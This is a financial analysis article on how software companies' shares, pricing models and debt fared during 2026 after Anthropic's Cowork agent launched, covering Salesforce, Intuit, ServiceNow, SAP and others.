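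Thomson Reuters shares rose the most among the companies linked to the event. *Thomson Reuters (TRI) Soars 11.4% as AI Business Attracts 1M Customers* (Ballesteros, 2026) reports that its New York shares closed 11.4% higher, at $90.09. Some accounts give a rise of almost 12%, which is the figure for its Toronto shares in the early afternoon (BNN Bloomberg, *Thomson Reuters says one million professionals using CoCounsel, shares soar*, 2026). Anthropic had named the company as a customer, and Thomson Reuters also announced that day that its legal assistant CoCounsel had reached one million users, so nobody can say how much each piece of news contributed. It was the shares' best day since 2009, according to Soni, a reporter for Reuters (which Thomson Reuters owns), but they would have had to rise almost 19% to undo the fall of 3 February alone.

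### Who gains from the connection?

White told Bousquette that Cowork was "sort of a front door for work". If people come to use it that way, Anthropic will deal with them every day while the software company's product runs in the background. Bargaining power will then depend on which company the customer could more easily replace.

For customer records, Anthropic is probably easier to replace than Salesforce. Salesforce announced a connection called Claudeforce in August and one called ChatGPTforce in December, and it has another for Microsoft's Copilot. A sales team could therefore switch from Claude to ChatGPT and keep using the same records, whereas moving the records out of Salesforce would be a large project. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) argues on these grounds that AI models are becoming interchangeable and that Salesforce holds the scarce asset, its customers'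 data. Thomson Reuters also uses models from several suppliers, its chief executive, Steve Hasker, said at the February event, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic expands Cowork plugins across enterprise functions*.

Financial data companies are in a weaker position when their products overlap with competitors' products. If Claude fetches the numbers, an employer can switch to a cheaper source at the next renewal, and its analysts may hardly notice. Data that nobody else sells would still fetch a high price.

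Capelouto (2026), in *Software and data firms rush to meet customers inside the chatbot*, found that these companies had no standard pricing method by late August. An analyst using agents can send many times more queries than before, so a price per person no longer reflects use. Moody's was charging by each customer's expected use, while FactSet and S&P Global said their pricing was still evolving. Customers must also pay for the AI's tokens, which limits how much these companies can charge.

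Henriques' argument also has a weakness, because the records in Salesforce belong to its customers, who can copy them elsewhere or let another company's agent work on them. Salesforce's advantage therefore depends partly on how easily it lets them do so.

### Tolls on outside agents

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought that linking Claude to office programs was a good first step for Anthropic, but that the key step would be reaching companies' transactional data, such as orders, payments and staff changes. Systems of record hold this data, and several makers of these systems have begun to charge outside agents for access or block them.

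Yamini Rangan, chief executive of HubSpot, which sells customer-records software mainly to smaller firms, told investors in February how the company would treat agents that pull out data: "We will monitor it, we will meter it and we will monetize it." For two decades, software companies had mostly let customers move data between products for free, even to rivals, because this reassured buyers that they could switch later.

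ServiceNow went further and began charging customers when outside agents use data in its products. The agents must go through a layer called Action Fabric, and the customer pays based on how many operations they complete, PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026) reports. Claude Cowork was the first outside agent to connect to Action Fabric. Mark Murphy, an analyst at JPMorgan, called the charge essentially a tax on customers who use other companies' agents with their own data, The Information reported. Datadog instead set a cap of 5,000 requests a day or 50,000 a month, so an agent running at the daily limit would use up the month's allowance in ten days.

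SAP has the strictest rules. Since April, its policy has barred outside agents from planning and carrying out sequences of requests to its systems, except through routes SAP approves. SAP's reasons are that automated traffic has grown several times faster than human use and that unapproved agents can get around security controls. Both are real problems, and Anthropic itself warned that attackers could trick Cowork with hidden instructions. But the rules also protect SAP's own agents from competition.

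SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, told investors that "we are not going to charge" customers for access to their data, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. His statement still allows SAP to charge for the approved routes to that data. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) urged customers to push back before SAP began enforcing its API policy on 9 June, and noted that SAP had not said what the routes would cost from 2027.

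Software companies that charge for agents' access to data can capture some of the money that agents save customers. Valvoline, an American car-care company, told McLaughlin and colleagues that it had avoided spending about $115,000 on an extra security tool from CrowdStrike by using an agent from the start-up Torq to go through login data in Valvoline's Microsoft software. If Microsoft charged $50,000 a year for that access, it would receive nearly half the saving, and CrowdStrike would receive none.

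George Fraser, who runs the data-copying company Fivetran, predicted that any company restricting access would be "going to war with their own customers". Fraser has an interest in the matter because Fivetran depends on open access, but large customers can retaliate when their contracts come up for renewal. Access fees are also hard to enforce against agents that control a mouse and keyboard, because their activity looks much like a person's. When the freelance-work site Upwork noticed its users' agents trying to hire people through its web pages, it responded with a free connector. Upwork could offer this for free because it earns its money when a hire goes through.

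### What would replace the seat?

Salesforce sells its own agents, called Agentforce. It began charging for them per action in May 2025 (Salesforce, 2025), eight months before Cowork came out. The move away from per-seat pricing therefore began before Cowork, though Cowork gave investors a reason to care about it.

Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists several ways to pay. The top editions of its products, which include agents for employees, start at $550 per user per month. Customers can instead pay 10 cents for each action an agent takes, such as looking up a case, or $2 for each request from a member of the public that the agent resolves.

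Suppose an employer pays Salesforce $5,500 a month for ten support workers' seats, at $550 each, and cancels them when an agent takes over all the work. In Salesforce's pricing example, each worker handles three cases a day for 20 days a month, with three actions per case. The table also shows a busier office where each worker handles 20 cases a day.

| How the employer pays | 3 cases per worker per day | 20 cases per worker per day |
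|---|---|---|
| Ten seats | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| Agent, 10 cents per action | $180 | $1,200 |
| Agent, $2 per resolved case | $1,200 | $8,000 |

If Salesforce charges by the action, it loses most of its revenue in both offices. If it charges by the resolved case, it loses 78% in the quiet office and gains 45% in the busy one. Charging by the case brings in as much as charging by the seat at 275 resolved cases per worker per month, or about 14 a working day. If seats were cheaper, Salesforce would need fewer cases to earn more than it does from seats.

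Real agents pass some cases to people, so the employer would keep a few seats. Salesforce also has to pay for the AI behind each answer, so even in the busy office its profit would grow by less than its revenue, or might shrink.

The price per resolved case depends on what counts as resolved. Martin asked Salesforce for its rules and reports them in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. To count as resolved, an exchange must include at least two turns of messages, and the customer's last feedback must not be clearly negative. Salesforce generally doesn't charge if a person has to take over. But if a customer exchanges enough messages, gives up in frustration and closes the window, the case counts as resolved after two hours. Salesforce told Martin that it cannot tell why a customer left.

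Other companies have made similar changes. The Information reported that Adobe said in April it would charge for agents only when they work. Microsoft has experimented with charging per agent.

Many buyers dislike bills that rise and fall with use, so Salesforce also offers a fixed price for a whole company. Salesforce's *Buying Models* describes this contract, the Agentic Enterprise License Agreement, as giving unlimited use of the services that Salesforce would otherwise meter. It lasts two or three years, according to Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors*. If the ten workers' employer has such a contract and cancels their seats, Salesforce loses the $5,500 a month and earns nothing extra for the agent's work until renewal. Salesforce's chief revenue officer, Miguel Milano, said the company was willing to lose money on some AI deals. That makes sense if customers come to depend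 on the agents and later accept a higher price, but cheaper agents may be available by then.

Salesforce has also opened its products to other companies' agents, in an overhaul it calls Headless 360. According to the licensing consultancy Redress Compliance, every request must come from an account with a Salesforce licence, and some requests cost extra. As of June, Salesforce had created a charge for agents that read or change records but had not announced the rate. The rate will matter a great deal to Salesforce and its customers if one licensed account can do ten people's work.

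### Agentforce's missing figure

Software companies could answer the fear of agents by showing that customers were buying the agents they sold. In February Salesforce reported that Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current contracts, had grown 169% in a year to $800 million, and that the company had closed 29,000 deals. By August the recurring revenue was $1.5 billion, according to Henriques.

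That is fast growth for a new product, but $800 million was about 2% of Salesforce's yearly revenue, and $1.5 billion is a little over 3%. If seat revenue fell by 4%, Salesforce would lose more than Agentforce brought in.

In its results of 2 December, Salesforce stopped reporting Agentforce revenue, according to Jadeja's *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders* (2026). It reported instead that its agents and AI features had handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period on a restated basis, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Salesforce may have dropped the revenue figure because it was unflattering, since companies seldom drop flattering ones. It may also have done so because a fixed contract covers Agentforce and other products for one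 fee, which makes any split between them somewhat arbitrary. Shareholders can infer little about revenue from the task count because some customers pay nothing extra for each task.

Salesforce is also buying agents from other companies. It paid $3.6 billion for the customer-service start-up Fin and agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which automates similar work, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. The two prices total more than four times the yearly revenue Agentforce had reached by August.

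### What the executives said

Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave the most quoted defence of the software industry on 3 February, during the worst of the selling. He told a conference in San Francisco that the idea of AI replacing software tools was "the most illogical thing in the world", because AI would use existing tools instead of rebuilding them (Daily Sabah, *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools*). He repeated the view after Nvidia's results later that month (Khan, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang believes markets are wrong on software selloff*).

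Huang's argument is a fair reply to people who expect every company to write its own Salesforce. It does not address the risk that customers will buy fewer seats, because one agent could use the existing tool on behalf of ten people. Nvidia sells more chips if software companies add AI to their products, so Huang had a reason to want them to prosper.

ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, said that competition with OpenAI and Anthropic was "in people's imagination", since the companies did different things and worked together. "Why partner with them if they're out to destroy you?" he asked. A company may, however, work with a future rival because its customers already use the rival's product. McLaughlin and colleagues reported that OpenAI had told its own investors the week before that it expected its products to replace software from companies including Salesforce, Workday, Adobe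 and Atlassian. Both OpenAI and McDermott were trying to impress investors, so OpenAI's forecast deserves as much suspicion as his reassurance.

McDermott cancelled a planned sale of his ServiceNow shares, and Michael Cannon-Brookes cancelled a planned sale of his Atlassian shares. Cancelling a sale is slightly better evidence of confidence than a speech, but selling at such low prices would have been unattractive anyway.

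Hasker credited Thomson Reuters' rise on 24 February to its strategy, and said that in legal AI "substance matters more than hype". Other executives at the company pointed to its archives, which they told Reuters include hundreds of years of British legal papers and more than a century of American ones, many never digitised or published. A rival cannot get those from the internet, though it is unclear how often lawyers need them. Thomson Reuters both buys Anthropic's models and competes with its legal plugin, so Hasker had to praise the technology while arguing that it was not enough. In May the company connected CoCounsel to Claude so that lawyers could start work in either product, according to Thomson Reuters (2026).

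Workday's chief executive, Carl Eschenbach, insisted in January that AI was "a tailwind for us". In February, with its shares down 37% for the year, Workday replaced him with one of its founders, Aneel Bhusri. Bhusri soon said that charging for AI agents' access offered considerable financial upside.

CRN's *Salesforce Q4 Earnings* reports that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, said on 25 February, "This is not our first SaaSpocalypse." Benioff gave the crash of 2020 as an example. The pandemic behind that crash gave companies no reason to expect to need less software in the long run, so Salesforce's recovery from it is a weak guide to this one. In December he was still calling seats "durable". Salesforce's shares fell more than 10% in late trading that day after a disappointing forecast.

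### Salesforce buys its own shares

Benioff also announced that Salesforce would spend up to $50 billion on its own shares. This was 27% of the company's market value, according to Morningstar's *Salesforce's record $50 billion stock-buyback plan is proving controversial on Wall Street* (2026). Half went into an accelerated buyback, in which a company pays banks in advance and receives many of the shares at once. Salesforce (2026) says it received the first shares, about 103 million, on 16 March, but Fortune (2026) says the buyback started in late May, when Salesforce published its next results.

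A buyback divides a company's profit among fewer shares. When The Motley Fool published *Salesforce Borrowed $25 Billion to Buy Its Own Stock*, Salesforce's share count was down 10% from a year earlier, which would raise earnings per share by about 11% even if total profit did not change. Using earnings per share to judge whether AI has hurt Salesforce therefore requires adjusting for the smaller share count.

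Salesforce borrowed the $25 billion and cut its forecast for cash flow growth that year from 9–10% to 4–5%. Whether the deal pays off depends on the same question that divided investors in February. The shares then cost 11.5 times the next year's expected cash flow, so $25 billion bought about $2.2 billion of cash flow a year. At an interest rate of 5%, the loans would cost $1.25 billion a year, and the remaining shareholders would gain. The interest would stay the same if Salesforce's cash flow fell, so they would lose if it fell by more than about 42%.

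## Were the investors who sold right?

The answer depends on which shares they sold and when. By early October, software shares as a group were higher than at the start of the year, and the selling in February looked like a mistake. By late November, they had lost much of that gain. Intuit, Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow were each down at least 30% for the year.

### The recovery

Software shares rose little in the first weeks after the April low. In June, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, and shares in the consultancy Accenture fell by nearly 20%. The recovery began late that month. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reports that the software index had its biggest quarterly rise since the second quarter of 2020 between July and September. On 6 October the index was up 5% for the year and at its highest since November 2025.

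Jose credits partnerships with AI companies and strong earnings from Salesforce, ServiceNow and Accenture, among others. Chip shares had done far better, with the Philadelphia semiconductor index up 87.5% for the year. Investors who had swapped software for chips in January were therefore better off so far.

IGV also recovered. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it rose 41.5% between 13 April and 12 October, while a fund that follows the S&P 500 rose 13.4%. IGV was still worth slightly less than a year earlier. A CNBC television presenter put the six-month gain in software shares at over 50%, which must refer to other shares or another starting date.

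### The November decline

The trouble began in October. *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread* (Moadel, 2026) reports that IGV fell 4% on the morning of 16 October as investors questioned who would pay for all the planned AI data centres. Late in the month, ServiceNow gave a cautious forecast and its shares fell 19%. Salesforce shares fell 6% at the same time without any announcement from the company, according to *Salesforce Aktie* (AktienCheck, 2026).

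On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, after a campaign in which candidates from both parties attacked data centres. AI-related shares fell heavily over the next two days. On 5 November, CrowdStrike was down 9% in afternoon trading, and Palantir and the security company Okta were down 10%. Investors were selling the shares that had risen most. Moadel (2026), in *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%*, found that software shares that had already suffered from fear of AI barely moved.

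Investors soon went back to selling shares that had fallen that year. On 10 November, new Claude tools for spreadsheets, whiteboards and meetings pushed down Microsoft and other software shares, according to the market updates in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q1 2027* (2026). On 17 November, Salesforce fell 9.5%, Intuit and ServiceNow each fell about 7%, and IGV fell 3.3%.

Salesforce had published no new results that day. AktienCheck reports two explanations for the fall. A series of technology outages had made investors worry that attackers could use AI against software companies, and fund managers were selling software shares so they could buy Anthropic's, which were about to start trading. Baystreet.ca's *What Software Stocks Like CRM, INTU, and NOW Plunged* instead attributes the fall to panic about competition from Anthropic.

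A fund that wants to put 2% of its money into Anthropic has to sell something to make room, and a share it already doubts is an easy choice. Such sales would lower Salesforce's price even if nobody had changed their forecast of its profits. But fear of Anthropic would push down the same shares, so nobody can tell from the day's prices which explanation is right. The outages are a weaker explanation for Salesforce's loss, since they threatened Salesforce no more than they threatened most other software companies.

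*Software Shares Escape the AI Retreat* (Herbert, 2026), a *Financial Times* article, reported that by 26 November the software index was slightly down for the year and the S&P 500's index of chipmakers was down a little more. That chip index differs from the Philadelphia index, but the reversal since October was still very large. The Nasdaq 100 had fallen more than 20% from its peak. Maximilian Uleer, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, told Herbert that investors now saw chipmakers just as they had seen software companies six to nine months earlier.

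IGV had probably done worse than the software index. CFi.CN's *AI Hits Software Shares as a 65-Billion Debt Wall Approaches* (2026) reports that an unnamed software fund, probably IGV, was down about 10% for the year by 25 November. Microsoft would explain much of the gap, because its shares had recovered well and it makes up much more of the software index than of IGV.

### When did they sell?

The table shows what happened to IGV after four possible selling dates. The late November column uses a price of about $95, which is what the fund's price would be if it were down exactly 10% for the year.

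| Date of sale | IGV price | Change by 12 October | Change by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January, before the launch | $105.05 | +6% | −9% |
| 16 January, end of launch week | $98.37 | +13% | −3% |
| 30 January, plugins released | $90.05 | +24% | +6% |
| 13 April, near the low | $78.69 | +41% | +21% |

Investors who sold just before Cowork came out missed a small gain by October but had avoided a loss by late November. Those who sold in April, or at the low in early February when IGV touched $79.65, would have done better to hold until either date. The fund was about 19% above that low in late November, after the autumn's bad news.

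This fits the account of February as a month of forced and automatic selling, when an investor could be right to worry about the software industry and still lose money by selling its shares.

Much also depended on what the sellers bought. An investor who sold IGV on 13 April and moved $100 into an S&P 500 fund had about $113 by 12 October, compared with $141 for someone who had kept IGV. Moving into chip shares in January looked like a very good decision for nine months, but much of that advantage disappeared in November.

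### Which shares did they sell?

The differences between companies were much larger than the fund's movements. In the table below, the 5 November figures come from Moadel, the ServiceNow figure from AktienCheck, and the others from Herbert.

| Company | Change in share price since New Year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | +98% | 5 November |
| Palo Alto Networks | +89% | 26 November |
| CrowdStrike | +72% | 26 November |
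| Palantir | −13% | 5 November |
| Salesforce | down more than 30% | 26 November |
| Adobe | down more than 30% | 26 November |
| ServiceNow | −43% | 20 November |
| Intuit | −58% | 26 November |

The first three sell security software. In early October the gains were even larger, and CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet had all more than doubled since the start of the year. Companies were spending heavily on security because AI had made attacks easier, so better AI brought these businesses more customers.

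Anyone who sold CrowdStrike or Okta on 20 February, on the theory that Anthropic's new tool for finding flaws would replace security software, made one of the worst trades of the year. Selling Intuit on the same theory worked, even on 17 February, when it might have seemed far too late because the shares were already down 40% for the year. They lost about another 30% by late November.

ServiceNow traded at $141.68 on 16 October, only about 8% below its price at New Year, and investors who had sold in February seemed to have been wrong. But the shares then fell 38% in five weeks, closing at $87.61 on 20 November.

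Kristina Hooper, chief market strategist at Man Group, told Herbert that markets did not know who AI's winners and losers would be, and called 2026 a guessing game. The record supports her. Investors treated software companies alike in February and had split them into winners and losers by autumn, but they kept changing their minds about which companies were which.

Fast growth didn't protect share prices either. Palantir's revenue grew 96% in the third quarter, to $2.31 billion, and the company raised its forecast for the year. Its shares still fell to about a quarter below their 9 October record. Investors had already paid for extraordinary growth, and they wanted to pay less for it when they became nervous about AI spending.

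### What Intuit reported

Intuit's business kept growing while its shares lost more than half their value. In the quarter ending in October, its revenue rose 12%. But on 19 November it lowered its revenue forecast for the year ending in July 2027 to between $23.08 billion and $23.37 billion, or growth of 8% to 9%. It also agreed to sell Mailchimp, its email marketing service, for about $3.7 billion.

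This was Intuit's second disappointing forecast in three months. In August it had forecast revenue of up to $23.51 billion, less than analysts expected, and its shares fell about 9% in late trading, according to *Intuit hits a record milestone of $20 billion in revenue* (Estrada, 2026). The forecast was low partly because Intuit had decided to accept less revenue per TurboTax customer to win customers faster. Its chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, said he was "personally dissatisfied" with the company's performance in tax software for people who prepare their own returns and in cheaper products for small businesses.

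The number of TurboTax returns and products sold fell 2%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q4 2026* (2026). The drop was small, but investors who sold in January had been worried about this kind of decline. QuickBooks' online accounting revenue grew 20%, helped by higher prices and new customers. Revenue from Intuit's three favoured businesses, which include tax preparation with help from an expert, grew 34%.

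The results for the expensive products fit the argument by Siti Panigrahi of Mizuho that people would not trust a general-purpose agent with tax. But Intuit was struggling with its cheap products, which handle simple returns, where mistakes cost less and an agent is easiest to trust. The results don't show that customers left for AI. They may have gone to a cheaper rival, and Goodarzi blamed Intuit for neglecting efforts to win new customers.

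At $321 on 17 November, Intuit's shares cost about 14 times the yearly earnings that the company had forecast in August. Intuit expected those earnings to grow by at least 23%, though it had changed how it calculates them, so the comparison with earlier years is imperfect. Investors would have paid far more for the shares if they had expected growth to continue at that rate. They evidently believed the forecast for 2027 but doubted that such growth would last.

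### What Salesforce reported

Salesforce's results gave the optimists more support. In August, Salesforce (2026) reported that revenue under contract and due within 12 months had grown 14% in a year. It also said that the yearly value of new orders, after subtracting lost ones, was growing at its fastest rate in four years. This growth is the closest thing in its results to evidence that customers were staying.

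In the quarter to 31 October, Salesforce's revenue rose 13% to $11.6 billion. Informatica, a data management company Salesforce acquired in November 2025, contributed $470 million of that revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, growth was about 8.5%. The same calculation for the previous quarter gives between 6% and 7%, so underlying growth did speed up, though the newly acquired start-up Fin and another acquisition, Contentful, contributed a little to that.

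Salesforce then forecast growth of 8% to 10% for the next quarter, and its shares fell more than 10% in late trading. Growth would slow from 13% mostly because Salesforce already owned Informatica for most of the same quarter a year earlier, so the purchase adds little to growth. Analysts knew this, but the middle of the forecast was still about 1% below their estimate, according to Wheatley's figures. Salesforce also expected contracted revenue for the next 12 months to grow 9%, while analysts had hoped for 11%.

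A fall of more than 10% over a gap of 1% makes sense only if investors took the gap as a sign about later years. Shareholders had been told all year that AI would slowly erode Salesforce's growth, and they were watching for the first hint of it.

Profit is harder to interpret. Salesforce's net income fell 2.5%, but its earnings per share rose 13% because the buyback had reduced the number of shares by about 14%. Free cash flow fell by a third from a year earlier, after rising 81% in the quarter before. Customers pay at different times of year, so one quarter of cash flow means little on its own.

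Chief executive Marc Benioff also told analysts that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts with customers of every size. Longer contracts secure revenue, and they may mean customers are confident they will still need Salesforce in three years. But they also delay customers' decisions about whether to renew. A customer that signs for three years in 2026 can stop using half its seats without reducing Salesforce's revenue until 2029.

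### Earnings or a higher multiple?

Shares can recover because companies will earn more or because investors are willing to pay a higher multiple of the same earnings. A rise in earnings would be better evidence that the sellers were wrong.

At the end of March, analysts expected the companies in the software index to increase their earnings by 13.8% in 2026. By October they expected 20.6%, according to LSEG data that Jose cites. For every $100 the companies earned in 2025, the forecast for 2026 therefore rose from $113.80 to $120.60, or about 6%. IGV rose 41%. Dividing 1.41 by 1.06 gives about 1.33, so by this estimate the multiple rose by a third, which accounts for most of the gain.

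The calculation combines earnings for the software index with the price of IGV, which holds a different group of shares, and the dates differ by a couple of weeks. It also doesn't adjust for the 12-month forecast period moving from mostly 2026 in April to mostly 2027 in October. If analysts expected earnings to grow by 15% in 2027 (an assumed figure), that shift alone would raise expected earnings by about 7%.

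| What the calculation counts | Rise in expected earnings | Rise in the multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Higher forecasts for 2026 | 6% | 33% |
| Higher forecasts and six months of growth | 14% | 25% |

Either way, most of the gain came from a higher multiple. Ehsan reached the same conclusion more simply, arguing that software companies' profit growth rarely speeds up enough to explain a 41% gain in six months. Ehsan also warned that a higher multiple "can unwind in one weak guidance cycle", meaning one season of disappointing company forecasts. ServiceNow's 19% fall came about two weeks later.

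A modest change of opinion was enough to produce the rebound. In mid-April the index that IGV follows had a forward multiple of about 21, so an increase of a quarter to a third would take it to between 26 and 28, still well below its ten-year average of 34. In the simple formula for valuing a company that grows at a constant rate, the multiple rises from 21 to 27 if investors raise their forecast of long-term growth by about one percentage point. Nobody can forecast growth in the 2030s that precisely, and investors could just as easily lower their forecast again.

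The 6% is still evidence against some of the sellers. In February, Jeffrey Favuzza of Jefferies found it hard to see what would lift software companies' results in 2026 or 2027. Analysts then raised their 2026 forecasts considerably. Anyone who sold because they expected profits to suffer within months was wrong about the index as a whole, although Microsoft is so large that its profits could account for much of the improvement.

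### Overdone or early?

In October several analysts concluded that the fear had been excessive. Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial told Jose that AI had been "more of an enabler" than a disruptor for many software companies. Marija Veitmane, head of equity strategy at State Street, told Herbert in November that it was far too simple to think the world would no longer need software companies. Veitmane added that many of the largest still had strong profits and reliable sales.

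Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, said the SaaSpocalypse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. She is often grouped with those who think the sellers were wrong, but her claim was only about speed and doesn't rule out a SaaSpocalypse later, in 2028 for example.

Henriques and two co-authors made the boldest case in August, calling the selling a panic that had wrongly punished clear winners from AI. Their first example was Salesforce, which was down about 20% for the year at that point and more than 30% three months later, before its disappointing December forecast. A reader who bought Salesforce on their advice lost money over those three months, though that is too short a period to settle an argument about the long term. They also conceded that the list of software companies that look vulnerable "is a long one".

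By August, Henriques and colleagues wrote, few people were still predicting the death of software companies. Pessimists now expected the companies to pay more to win each customer and to have less power to raise prices, which would reduce their profit margins. Henriques and colleagues rejected this too. Yet the day before, Intuit had told investors that it would accept less revenue per TurboTax customer to attract more customers, which is close to what the pessimists expected.

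Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Management, thinks the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres should be running. Mulberry expects the extra capacity to make AI programming a bigger threat to traditional software companies. This reasoning seems sound, because companies already complain about the cost of using AI, and more capacity should make it cheaper to have agents write and maintain software.

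The date is less certain. Voters and politicians who oppose data centres could delay the capacity that Mulberry is counting on, which would give software companies more time. Long contracts would also delay the effect on their revenue.

Ehsan suggests watching whether existing customers spend more each year, how many seats they buy, and whether software companies start charging by use. Seat numbers would be the most direct evidence, because rising prices can hide a loss of users.

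Analysts disagree widely about what Salesforce is worth. In mid-November, the average target price among 56 analysts was $287, nearly 50% above the market price, and targets ranged from $165 to $475. Forecasts that far apart suggest the results so far fit both views.

Lenders became more worried during the year, even as shares recovered. The yield on loans to heavily indebted software companies rose from about 9% at the start of 2026 to more than 13% in November, while the average for heavily indebted companies in all industries was below 10%, according to CFi.CN. Apollo's chief economist blamed both AI and persistently high interest rates. But high rates affect every borrower, so software's higher yields mostly reflect doubts about software.

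The yield matters when a loan falls due. A company that owes $200 million at 9% pays $18 million a year in interest, and replacing the loan at 13% would raise that to $26 million. If it has $30 million a year available for interest, it can pay, but losing 5% of its customers might leave it unable to. Private equity funds bought many software companies with seven-year loans in 2021 and 2022, and about $65 billion of that debt falls due in 2028 and 2029. About $45 billion of it is rated B− or lower, deep in the range that investors call junk.
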